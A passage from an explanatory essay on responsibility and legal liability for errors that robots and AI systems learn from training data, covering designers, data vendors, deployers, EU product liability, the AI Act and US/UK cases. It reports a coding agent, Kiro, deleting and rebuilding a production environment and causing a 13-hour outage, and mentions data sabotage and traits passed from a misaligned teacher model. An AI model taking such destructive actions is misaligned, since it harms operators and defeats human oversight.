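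People who control robots remotely also depend on their equipment. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a team at the robotics company AgiBot explains that if the video lags behind the robot, the operator sees an overshoot too late, waits and then corrects it. Whoever built the controls can remove the lag that causes these detours. To find out what a robot learns from such movements, the team trained four policies to move blocks, each on 100 demonstrations, and varied the share with pauses and detours from 0% to 80%. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in the demonstrations but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. The robot took 32.6 seconds to finish when 80% of the demonstrations had pauses and detours, compared with 25.3 seconds when none did. In another test, letting a headset and software take over some of the controls cut the median time for picking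 something up from the floor and putting it on a table from 35.7 seconds to 16.7.

Whoever runs the recording can plan for even ordinary inattention. In *RoboMIND 2.0*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) expected their operators to get tired and distracted while controlling two robot arms for long sessions. They rotated shifts, provided a quiet room and had inspectors check the recordings for 12 kinds of fault, such as bumping into an object before grasping it. The inspectors discarded faulty recordings or had operators make them again.

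### When a data source should answer

The argument from the first mistake is much stronger when a data source deceives the designer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that managers often suspect annotators of taking pay for deliberately careless work. Someone who clicks at random is deceiving the client and should answer for that. However, random answers follow no pattern, so training may well remove their effect, in which case the client loses money but nobody is hurt. It is also hard to tell from the data whether a wrong answer came from a cheat or from an honest worker given five minutes for a three-hour video.

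Sabotage is more dangerous than random error because the false examples all teach the same wrong behavior. Suppose a dataset contains a million records but only 12 of some rare emergency. Somebody who supplies seven of those 12 can decide what a policy trained on the dataset does in that emergency. The saboteur is clearly to blame, because they know what the examples are for, control them and intend the harm. The designer may share the blame if nobody checked where the 12 records came from. But even a careful designer could miss some sabotage, such as flawed examples that do harm only when mixed with clean ones.

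Professionals should answer for errors when they have accepted a duty to protect the people the system will affect. A surgeon doesn't accept that duty just because their old videos end up in a dataset. But if the company hires another surgeon to confirm that the videos show safe technique, that surgeon does accept it, and should answer if they sign the form without watching the videos.

Vendors make similar promises. Adam Scraba of the chipmaker Nvidia told Shao that developers need to trust their labels and trace each one to the moment it describes. A vendor who falsely promises that an expert has checked every recording takes away the designer's reason to check them, and one such promise may cover a million recordings. But if the designer could have found the problem by sampling the recordings for an afternoon, the designer should answer for it too.

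The owner of a teacher model can be blamed, though the model itself can't. An owner who sells lists of numbers generated by a model known to be misaligned, without saying which model generated them, withholds the fact that the designer most needs. Treating an owner the same way would be unfair if another company copied the model's answers without permission, because that owner never offered them for training.

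### What designers choose

Designers choose whose actions to record, what training minimises, how the system turns probabilities into actions, and how to test it. Each choice can create or remove an error. For example, minimising squared error created one, and covering the dashboard removed one.

Designers can also find out how such systems fail. Researchers explained compounding error in 2010, and *SRT-H* (2025) planned for it when training a robot to clip and cut ducts and arteries in gallbladder removal. Data collectors deliberately put the robot into difficulties, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. A company that recorded only smooth operations today would have to explain why it ignored a known problem.

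Designers can often fix missing information too. When the AgiBot team's demonstrations did not show the cue the operator used to choose an arm, the robot chose the right arm only half the time, as it would by chance. When the demonstrations included looking for the cue, it always chose correctly. The operators could see the cue throughout, but the designers decided what to record.

Designers also decide for many people at once, and Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this affects which risks are reasonable to take. Suppose a surgical robot can use either of two techniques. The first always adds two days to the patient's hospital stay. The second adds none in 99% of cases and 100 days in the rest, an average of one day. A patient might reasonably prefer the certain two days. Over 10,000 patients, though, the second technique would almost certainly save thousands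 of days, so a designer has a strong case for choosing it. Thoma points out that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that they didn't design and that makes sense only across many cases. If the designer picks the second technique to reduce the total, the designer should justify that choice to the patients who spend 100 extra days in hospital.

### Defences open to designers

Designers can sometimes argue convincingly that nothing in the data warned them, as with insecure code before 2025 or traits hidden in lists of numbers. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) adds that people generally can't trace a learned behaviour to a particular choice by the designer or a particular experience. But designers can find a behaviour without tracing its cause. A test drive can reveal that a car doesn't brake even if nobody knows why.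 The defence is therefore much stronger when reasonable tests would have missed the failure than when it was merely invisible in the recordings. It also weakens with time, because once the first case is published, later designers know what to test for.

A second defence is that no system can be perfect. The *SRT-H* robot succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, but a robot that fails 30% of the time would get through eight operations without a failure about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 operations, a designer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. It would be unreasonable to blame researchers for not ruling out every rare failure, but we can expect designers to say how much they have tested and to limit the robot's use accordingly. Eight successes justify more experiments on pigs, but a company that released the robot for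 patients on that evidence couldn't excuse itself by saying that all robots sometimes fail.

Designers' most serious defence is that human performance is the fair standard. Thoma observes that we still judge such systems by human judgement, and that we aim for them to do about as well as the people they replace, or better. Suppose surgeons injure 10 patients in every 1,000 and a robot injures five. Refusing to use the robot would lead to five more injuries per 1,000 operations, so the designer did nothing wrong in releasing it. If bad luck caused all five of the robot's injuries, the designer may deserve no blame.

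But suppose three of the five injuries come from a fault that the designer knows about and could fix in a week. The comparison with surgeons justifies using the robot until the fix is ready, but not leaving the fault in place, just as a surgeon with an excellent record can't refuse to correct a known mistake. An average can also hide who gets hurt. If all five injuries fall on patients with an unusual anatomy whom surgeons treat safely, those patients have good reason to object, even though the total has halved.

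### What deployers control

Deployers usually can't change what a system has learned, but they decide where to use it. A data company in Karur gave NPR the example of a robot that learns to pick up the steel plates that many Indian households use, then breaks a ceramic plate by gripping it just as hard. The people who demonstrated with steel plates made no mistake. A hotel with ceramic plates could prevent the breakage by not having the robot handle them, but only if the designer has told the hotel which plates the robot was trained on.

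Small differences between the equipment used in training and in deployment can cause failures. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a robot built to remove an appendix. The component that recognised the stage of the operation "collapsed" with the endoscope used in deployment, so the surgeon had to select the stage. In AgiBot's tests, a robot whose joint sensors were not aligned with those used in training failed in all 30 trials. A technician could find such a misalignment by comparing the sensor readings in a standard pose. If the designer supplies this test and the hospital skips it, the hospital should answer for the result, but it has a good excuse if the designer never mentioned the test.

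Monitoring needs both the hospital and the company. If a fault appears once in 2,000 operations, a hospital that does 200 a year will see it about once a decade and may put it down to bad luck. A company that gets reports from 100 such hospitals would see about 10 cases a year. The hospital therefore has a duty to report what happened, and the company has a duty to collect the reports and act on them.

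Many deployers rely on a person to approve or stop the machine's actions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that this works only if that person knows why the system proposes an action and whether it can be reversed, has time to think, and can block it. One of their cases is Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon assigned to fix a fault in one of its services in December 2025. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions were too broad. The permissions contributed, but Amazon also required two people to approve such changes and had not extended that rule to AI agents. It could have required approval before the deletion began, since the engineer couldn't have interrupted it afterward.

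Deployers take on more responsibility if the system keeps learning from them. A hospital whose staff continue to train a surgical robot is also a data source, and may teach the robot habits that the designer never saw. The designer still has to justify both the decision to let the robot learn from its users and the limits on what it can learn.

### From control to responsibility

Technical findings can establish who was able to change an outcome, but not who ought to have done so. Consider a company whose robot copied a surgeon's slip:

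1. The company could have prevented the injury by lowering the sampling temperature, at almost no cost.
2. It knew about the risk, or should have known.
3. People who expose others to a risk ought to take cheap precautions against it.
4. The company therefore ought to have lowered the temperature, and must justify its failure to do so.

The first step is a technical finding, the second is partly one, and the third is a moral premise that no experiment on robots could confirm. Other moral premises would assign responsibility differently. If those who profit from a system should compensate the people it harms, the company owes the patient something even for an error that nobody could have prevented. If responsibility instead falls on whoever erred first, the surgeon is responsible.

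The premise about precautions is more reasonable than the one about first mistakes, because it requires only what people can do and gives them a reason to do it. However, being able to prevent a harm is not enough to make someone answerable for it. The firm that supplied the company's electricity could have stopped the training, and an outside researcher might have found the fault in an afternoon, but neither exposed patients to the robot or agreed to check it. That is why the third step mentions only people who create the risk, though the same demand applies to people who agree to guard against it, such as the surgeon who signs off the videos.

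A company might also try to escape responsibility by making itself unable to prevent harm, for example by keeping no record of which model wrote its training data. It would then have to justify keeping no record. It is harder to decide how expensive a precaution must be before a designer may leave it out. That is also a moral question, and reasonable people will answer it differently.

The table shows how the premise applies to each kind of error. The last column lists who must normally justify their conduct, and they deserve blame only if they can't.

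| Kind of error | Who could foresee it | Who could prevent it | Who should normally answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Designers and whoever runs the recording | Designers, through checks, voting or a lower temperature; data collectors, through better equipment and shorter shifts | Designers; deployers who raise the temperature against advice |
| Systematic errors | Designers who compare the data with an independent standard; professional bodies | Designers, through different data or a different objective; whoever writes faulty instructions | Designers and the authors of the instructions |
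| Misread aims | Designers; demonstrators, if someone asks them | Designers, by asking demonstrators what they wanted and what they could see | Designers; sources that conceal gaps in the records |
| Learner-added errors | Designers; deployers who know that their setting differs from the tested one | Designers, by letting the system act in tests; deployers, by keeping to tested settings | Designers; deployers who ignore warnings |
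| Sabotage | The saboteur; designers, in general terms | The saboteur; designers and vendors in part, by checking where data come from | The saboteur; designers or vendors who skip ordinary checks |

Designers appear in every row partly because all five errors are errors in what a system learns. A list of errors in how people use finished systems would include deployers much more often. Medsker and Virmani divide responsibility similarly. They hold that developers' responsibility is closest to the harm, deployers answer for permissions and oversight, and data workers need protection from liability for what they can't prevent. That protection should not cover data workers who deceive.

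### A hospital robot

A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on a single fact. A company buys 4,000 recordings of gallbladder removals from several hospitals and trains a robot to clip and cut the duct leading out of the gallbladder. The surgeons knew that their hospitals kept the videos, but not that anyone would train a robot on them. They occasionally misplaced a clip, each in a different way, then noticed and moved it. The company samples the robot's actions at a temperature of 1 and tests only how well it predicts recordings held back from training. At another hospital, the robot misplaces a clip, does not detect the error, cuts the wrong duct and injures a patient. The supervising surgeon had one second to stop it.

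The company should answer for this injury. It could have lowered the temperature, and it would probably have seen the problem if it had let the robot operate on models or animal organs. The recorded surgeons corrected their slips and harmed nobody. The hospital that bought the robot should explain why it accepted a system that leaves one second to intervene, but it could not have changed how the robot places clips.

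Suppose instead that most of the recorded surgeons put the clip in the same risky place. If textbooks warn against that, the company should still answer for the resulting injuries, because any independent surgeon could have pointed out the risk. The surgeons should answer to their own patients for the habit. But if the whole profession reasonably believed the place was safe, nobody is to blame for the first injury, although the company still owes the patient an explanation and perhaps compensation.

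Suppose instead that the surgeons placed every clip correctly, but chose the position using an X-ray on a second screen that the videos don't show. From the videos alone, the robot can't learn why the position varies, so it sometimes picks the wrong one. The company should have asked the surgeons what they were looking at. If it did ask, and the hospitals that sold the videos assured it that nothing was missing, much of the responsibility shifts to those hospitals.

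The robot could also injure the patient after drifting into a position that no surgeon had reached, even though the recordings were faultless and complete. In that case, the surgeons are not responsible. If the company sold the robot without ever testing it in operation, it has no good defence. But if it showed the robot how to recover from drift, ran 3,000 trials without a failure and told hospitals what risk remained, the patient may simply have been unlucky.

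Deceit changes who is to blame more than any honest mistake does. If the company paid one surgeon to demonstrate a rare anatomy, and that surgeon deliberately clipped the wrong duct on practice models and labelled it as correct, the surgeon is to blame for the injury. The company should also answer for the injury if it relied on that surgeon alone and had no one else review the demonstrations.

In another version, the robot works well until the hospital replaces its endoscope. If the company had warned in writing that it had tested only the original model, the hospital should answer for the resulting errors. If the company gave no warning, it should answer for them, provided that it knew or could easily have found out that the robot was sensitive to the change.

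In the last variation, the supervising surgeon has a clear alarm, a working stop button and 30 seconds to respond, but reads a text message instead. The surgeon now deserves a large share of the blame. But the company still has to explain why its robot misplaced the clip, because the company was responsible for preventing the kind of error the surgeon was supposed to catch.

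## How the law assigns liability for learned errors

In the European Union, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took every care. A patient injured by a surgical robot may therefore be able to win compensation by showing that the robot was unsafe, without proving that anyone was at fault. This rule suits learned errors because a victim seldom knows what was in the training data or who chose it.

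### Defective software in the European Union

The main European statute is the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which the EU adopted to replace a 1985 law. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 law still governs older products, but an older robot may come under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

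Under the old law, some lawyers argued that software was a product because it came on a disk. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, points out that this argument became irrelevant once people downloaded their software. Under the new Directive, software is a product wherever it runs, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

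A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including that their concentration may lapse. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a company can't escape liability by warning in the manual that its robot sometimes cuts the wrong duct.

The European Law Institute, an independent law-reform body, published a guide to these rules in June, *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). It explains that courts can judge software by its behaviour, without examining the code or comparing it with a correct version. In one example, somebody posts a home remedy for a skin disease online and mistakenly types that the poultice should stay on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. In the Institute's view, a platform that merely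 displays the post is not liable for a defective product, because information is not a product. But the platform is liable if its AI system generates the same bad advice from various sources. It may also be liable if its system has learned to show only the longest treatment time and hides posts with the correct one. The person makes the same typing error in each case, so the platform's liability depends on what its software does with the error.

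It is less clear how safe a learned system has to be. The European Law Institute notes that some software errors are unavoidable, and that a product isn't defective merely because it causes harm. Lawyers also disagree about whether a court may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. If it may, the maker of a robot that injures half as many patients as surgeons do has a good defence. Otherwise, the court might focus on a particular fault that patients could reasonably expect the robot not to have. In MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, the law professor Andrew Tettenborn asks what safety people should be entitled to expect from a program that learns by itself.

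Under the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unpredictability alone is no defence to a claim for compensation, although Matthias argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does unpredictably.

A narrower defence clears a manufacturer of liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What the company itself knew does not matter. Before 2025, a company whose model gave dangerous medical advice after training on insecure code might have tried this defence, but could have lost because ordinary tests would have revealed the problem. A manufacturer that can still update the product also has to keep up with new research, or it can lose the defence. Member states may abolish the defence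 for some products.

The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and private data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify, so the applicants St George's turned away could not have claimed under it, even though the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated.

### Proving that a learned system was defective

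The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This could be very hard with a neural network, so the Directive lets the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The law firm Freshfields warns its clients that this could include algorithms and training data, although courts can protect trade secrets.

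The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

A similar presumption can help the claimant prove causation, though the company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. A patient could therefore win without identifying the surgeon whose mistake the robot copied. This matters because a single failure can seldom be traced reliably to a single demonstration.

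A court can find a product defective without examining it if another from the same production series has already proved defective, so one successful claim may help later claimants. This rule could be especially useful in software cases because every copy of a trained policy is the same.

However, a company has to disclose only evidence that it has, so it can't hand over a record of which model wrote its training data if it never kept one. The court can make the company compile documents from what it did keep, and can presume a defect if the product lacks operating logs that the law required. But the Directive does not itself require companies to keep their training data.

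### Is training data a component?

A victim might also want to sue whoever supplied the bad demonstrations. If a defective component made the finished product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable alongside the product's manufacturer. The Directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible, raw material or related service", integrated into a product or connected with it. Training data are intangible and resemble a raw material, so they seem to qualify as a component.

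The European Law Institute reads the Directive more narrowly, concluding that data as such are not a product unless they form part of a related service, a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Live traffic data for a navigation system form part of such a service. Most training data don't qualify, because the robot would work as before if the company deleted every recording after training. But a vendor might be liable if it keeps sending new recordings to a robot that keeps learning.

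There is a case for a broader reading. Wagner would limit the exclusion to "pure information", such as wrong medical advice in an e-book. A claimant could argue that training data are more than pure information because they shape a robot's movements directly, whereas a reader can decide whether to follow a book. The Directive's preamble also suggests that a component need not be a product. If someone adds a component without the manufacturer's consent, the victim can sue the component's maker only "where the component itself is a product". That condition would be pointless if every component were a product. But the drafters may have been thinking only of related services, so this argument isn't conclusive.

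Wagner also holds that a component's maker must have controlled its integration into the finished product to be liable. The Directive's definition refers instead to control by the finished product's manufacturer. Suppose a company trains a robot on a hospital's surgical videos without permission. On Wagner's reading, the hospital is not liable because it had no control over how the company used them. The hospital has less protection under the Directive's definition, but it could probably still argue that it never placed the videos on the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet settled these questions.

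Even if data can be a component, the supplier has a defence when the fault lies in the finished product's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. This would protect an annotation company whose workers followed a client's bad instructions about checking drug doses, or a vendor whose driving videos were good but whose client's car learned from them to watch its own brake light. A vendor that mislabelled its recordings would not have this defence.

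### When the deployer is at fault

A hospital that uses somebody else's robot provides a service, so it is not normally liable under the Directive. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot without the original manufacturer's consent and puts it back into use. Retraining the robot on demonstrations by the hospital's own surgeons might count as a substantial modification if it changed what the robot does and made it more dangerous. A manufacturer that designed the robot to learn from its users remains liable. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) observes that the Directive covers such cases only to a limited extent.

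A patient who wants to sue the hospital for careless supervision has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. According to Wagner, it would have added rules on access to evidence and presumptions about fault and causation, but no new grounds for suing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the Council.

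### Duties to check the data

The EU's AI Act regulates training data directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software for hiring, education and credit, and many AI systems in medical devices. Under Article 10, the provider, usually the designer, must keep track of where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. It must also look for gaps, and for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct both. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

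The words "as far as possible" are important because an early draft demanded data that were free of errors and complete. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind called this unnecessary in some cases and impossible in others. They had a point, since the chess models trained on games full of mistakes and still outplayed the people they learned from. Flawless data do not guarantee a safe system, because a robot can drift into situations that no demonstrator recorded. The Act's articles on risk management, accuracy and robustness are more relevant to that problem.

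A provider may need to know people's ethnicity to check for bias, but European privacy law restricts the use of that information. The AI Act allows providers to use it for bias checks under strict conditions, and the 2026 amendments widened the permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Deployers have separate duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents. If they control the data fed into the system during use, they must make sure it is suitable. They do not have to audit the training data.

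These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendments, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

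The AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation, but a breach of it could help them in court. If a judge regards Article 10 as a mandatory safety rule and a provider broke it, the provider's product would be presumed defective. Because of the delay, there will be almost 20 months in which patients can sue over a new surgical robot under the Product Liability Directive but cannot rely on a breach of Article 10.

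### Negligence and design defects in the United States

American law differs between states, but people injured by a product commonly allege negligence, a defect in its design, or both. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a company could have removed a one-in-five chance of a $10 million injury by spending $1 million on test operations. The tests would have prevented $2 million in expected harm, so the company would struggle to justify skipping them.

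A design-defect claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. Depending on the state, the claimant must show that the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect, or that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For a learned error, the alternative could be a simple change, such as a lower sampling temperature or a camera positioned to exclude the dashboard. The European Law Institute notes that American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

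An older American rule may protect data vendors. The supplier of a sound raw material or component is generally not liable for a dangerous product that someone else makes from it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing the product. If courts apply this rule to training data, a vendor of accurate recordings would be fairly safe from liability, but less so if it helped choose the recordings for a particular robot.

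*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a court can hold a manufacturer liable even when the driver was plainly careless. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up a dropped phone. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

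The dispute concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, not habits copied from human drivers. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the system had detected the stop sign. The jury found McGee primarily responsible but also held Tesla liable for $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The trial judge upheld the judgment in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is still pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla and objects to a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the verdict survives, companies will find it harder to argue that a supervising driver's mistake excuses them, but it would do little to clarify their liability for what a system learned.

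### Liability for hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to St George's. Derek Mobley claims that Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs allege, but have not yet proved, that Workday's AI tools rely on employers' biases and flawed training data.

St George's wrote its own program, but Workday supplies software that other employers use to screen applicants. Mobley argues that Workday acts as those employers' agent. The court let this argument proceed, partly to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Otherwise, if an employer left screening to a vendor, applicants rejected by the vendor's software might have no claim against the vendor.

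Mobley relies on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. If software passed 30% of applicants under 40 and only 15% of those over 40, the older applicants could use the difference as evidence without tracing it to the training data. The defendant could then try to show a legitimate reason for the practice.

In 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) suggests there may be millions of them. Workday can ask the court to reconsider after both sides have exchanged evidence. It argues that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The judge in Mobley's case disagreed, and in July 2026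 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

Mobley can no longer count on much help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported part of the case earlier, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits based on disparate impact can continue.

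### Taking responsibility away from the driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with cars that drive themselves without a person watching the road. The Act defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who sits in such a car and could take over but is not controlling it. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person is generally not guilty of offences that result from how the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity has exceptions, and it does not cover matters such as whether the person is fit to drive.

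According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, each authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, and a car with no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator. The person in a supervised Tesla is still the driver, so they do not get a user-in-charge's immunity.

The Act also sets a standard that these cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", as quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, so a company could not defend rolling stops merely by showing that most people make them. Parliament left the provision defining the user-in-charge to come into force later, and in May 2026 the official text still listed changes to come.

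An earlier British law, from 2018, covers compensation. If an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

### Who pays, and who pays them back

These laws differ most in who has to pay the victim first. Suppose a pedestrian suffers a loss of 1 million, and a court would put two-thirds of the fault on a driver and one-third on the car's manufacturer. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the pedestrian collects about 333,000 from the manufacturer and has to get the rest from the driver. Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer whose car was defective owes the pedestrian the full million and has to recover any contribution from the driver under national law.

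| Law | Who pays the victim first | Whom the payer can pursue | What the victim must prove about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Any liable manufacturer, in full | Other liable companies; data suppliers, usually under contract | Usually nothing, if the system's behaviour shows the defect |
| Florida product liability | Each party, for its share of the fault | Suppliers, under contract | Nothing for many design defects; for negligence, perhaps what the company should have noticed |
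| US law on disparate impact | The employer, and perhaps the vendor as its agent | Each other, under contract | Nothing, if the outcomes show the disparity |
| British law on self-driving cars | The car's insurer | Whoever is legally responsible for the accident | Nothing, if the car caused the accident while driving itself |

Contracts matter most between the designer and the data supplier. Under the Directive, a company that has paid a victim can pursue others who are liable for the same defect. This does not include a data vendor that does not count as a component's manufacturer, so the designer needs a contract to recover its losses from that vendor. The vendor might promise that a surgeon has checked every recording, and agree to cover the designer's losses (an indemnity) if the check never took place.

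An indemnity protects the designer only up to the amount the vendor can pay, and the contract may set a lower limit. If the designer owes a patient €2 million and the contract caps the vendor's payment at €200,000, the designer bears the other €1.8 million. The designer may also have trouble proving that the unchecked recordings caused the injury, which it would need to do unless the contract makes the vendor pay for any breach. No such contract can reduce what the patient receives. The Directive lets a small software company and its customer agree that the customer will not seek reimbursement from the company, so the risk can also stay with the designer.

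The AI Act requires some of these contracts. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) cites Article 25(4), which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with suppliers of tools, services, components and processes. Labelling data is plausibly a service, but selling a finished dataset is less clearly one. The document recommends that regulators provide contract templates. Montinaro observes in *Responsible data sharing for AI* that the parties currently decide most of the terms themselves. Templates would be useful because a gig worker has little power to bargain over those terms.

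### Where liability and blame come apart

The law makes some companies pay for injuries even when they did nothing wrong, because compensation has purposes other than punishment. Wagner traces one of these purposes to Roger Traynor, a California judge who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against accidents and spread the cost among its customers. If a robot injures 20 patients in 100,000 operations and each injury costs €500,000, compensation adds €100 to the price of each operation, which every patient can bear more easily than one injured patient can bear the full €500,000.

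Wagner puts more weight on control. The manufacturer decides how a self-driving car behaves, so it should face the full cost of accidents when deciding how much safety to build in. This is close to the moral argument for holding designers answerable, but it does not require the company to have been careless. It also explains why a court may presume a defect when the truth is hard to find. Condemning a person on a presumption would be wrong, but making a company pay can be fair when it knows far more about the product than the victim does.

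The law also lets some blameworthy people avoid paying the victim. If a demonstrator sabotages a robot's training data, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, and the saboteur may have no money to reimburse the manufacturer. A claim under the Directive normally expires 10 years after the product reached the market, however badly the company behaved.

Blame matters again when a court considers punitive damages. In the Benavides appeal, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the driver was mainly at fault. The appeals court could accept that argument and cancel the $200 million in punitive damages while still requiring Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation.
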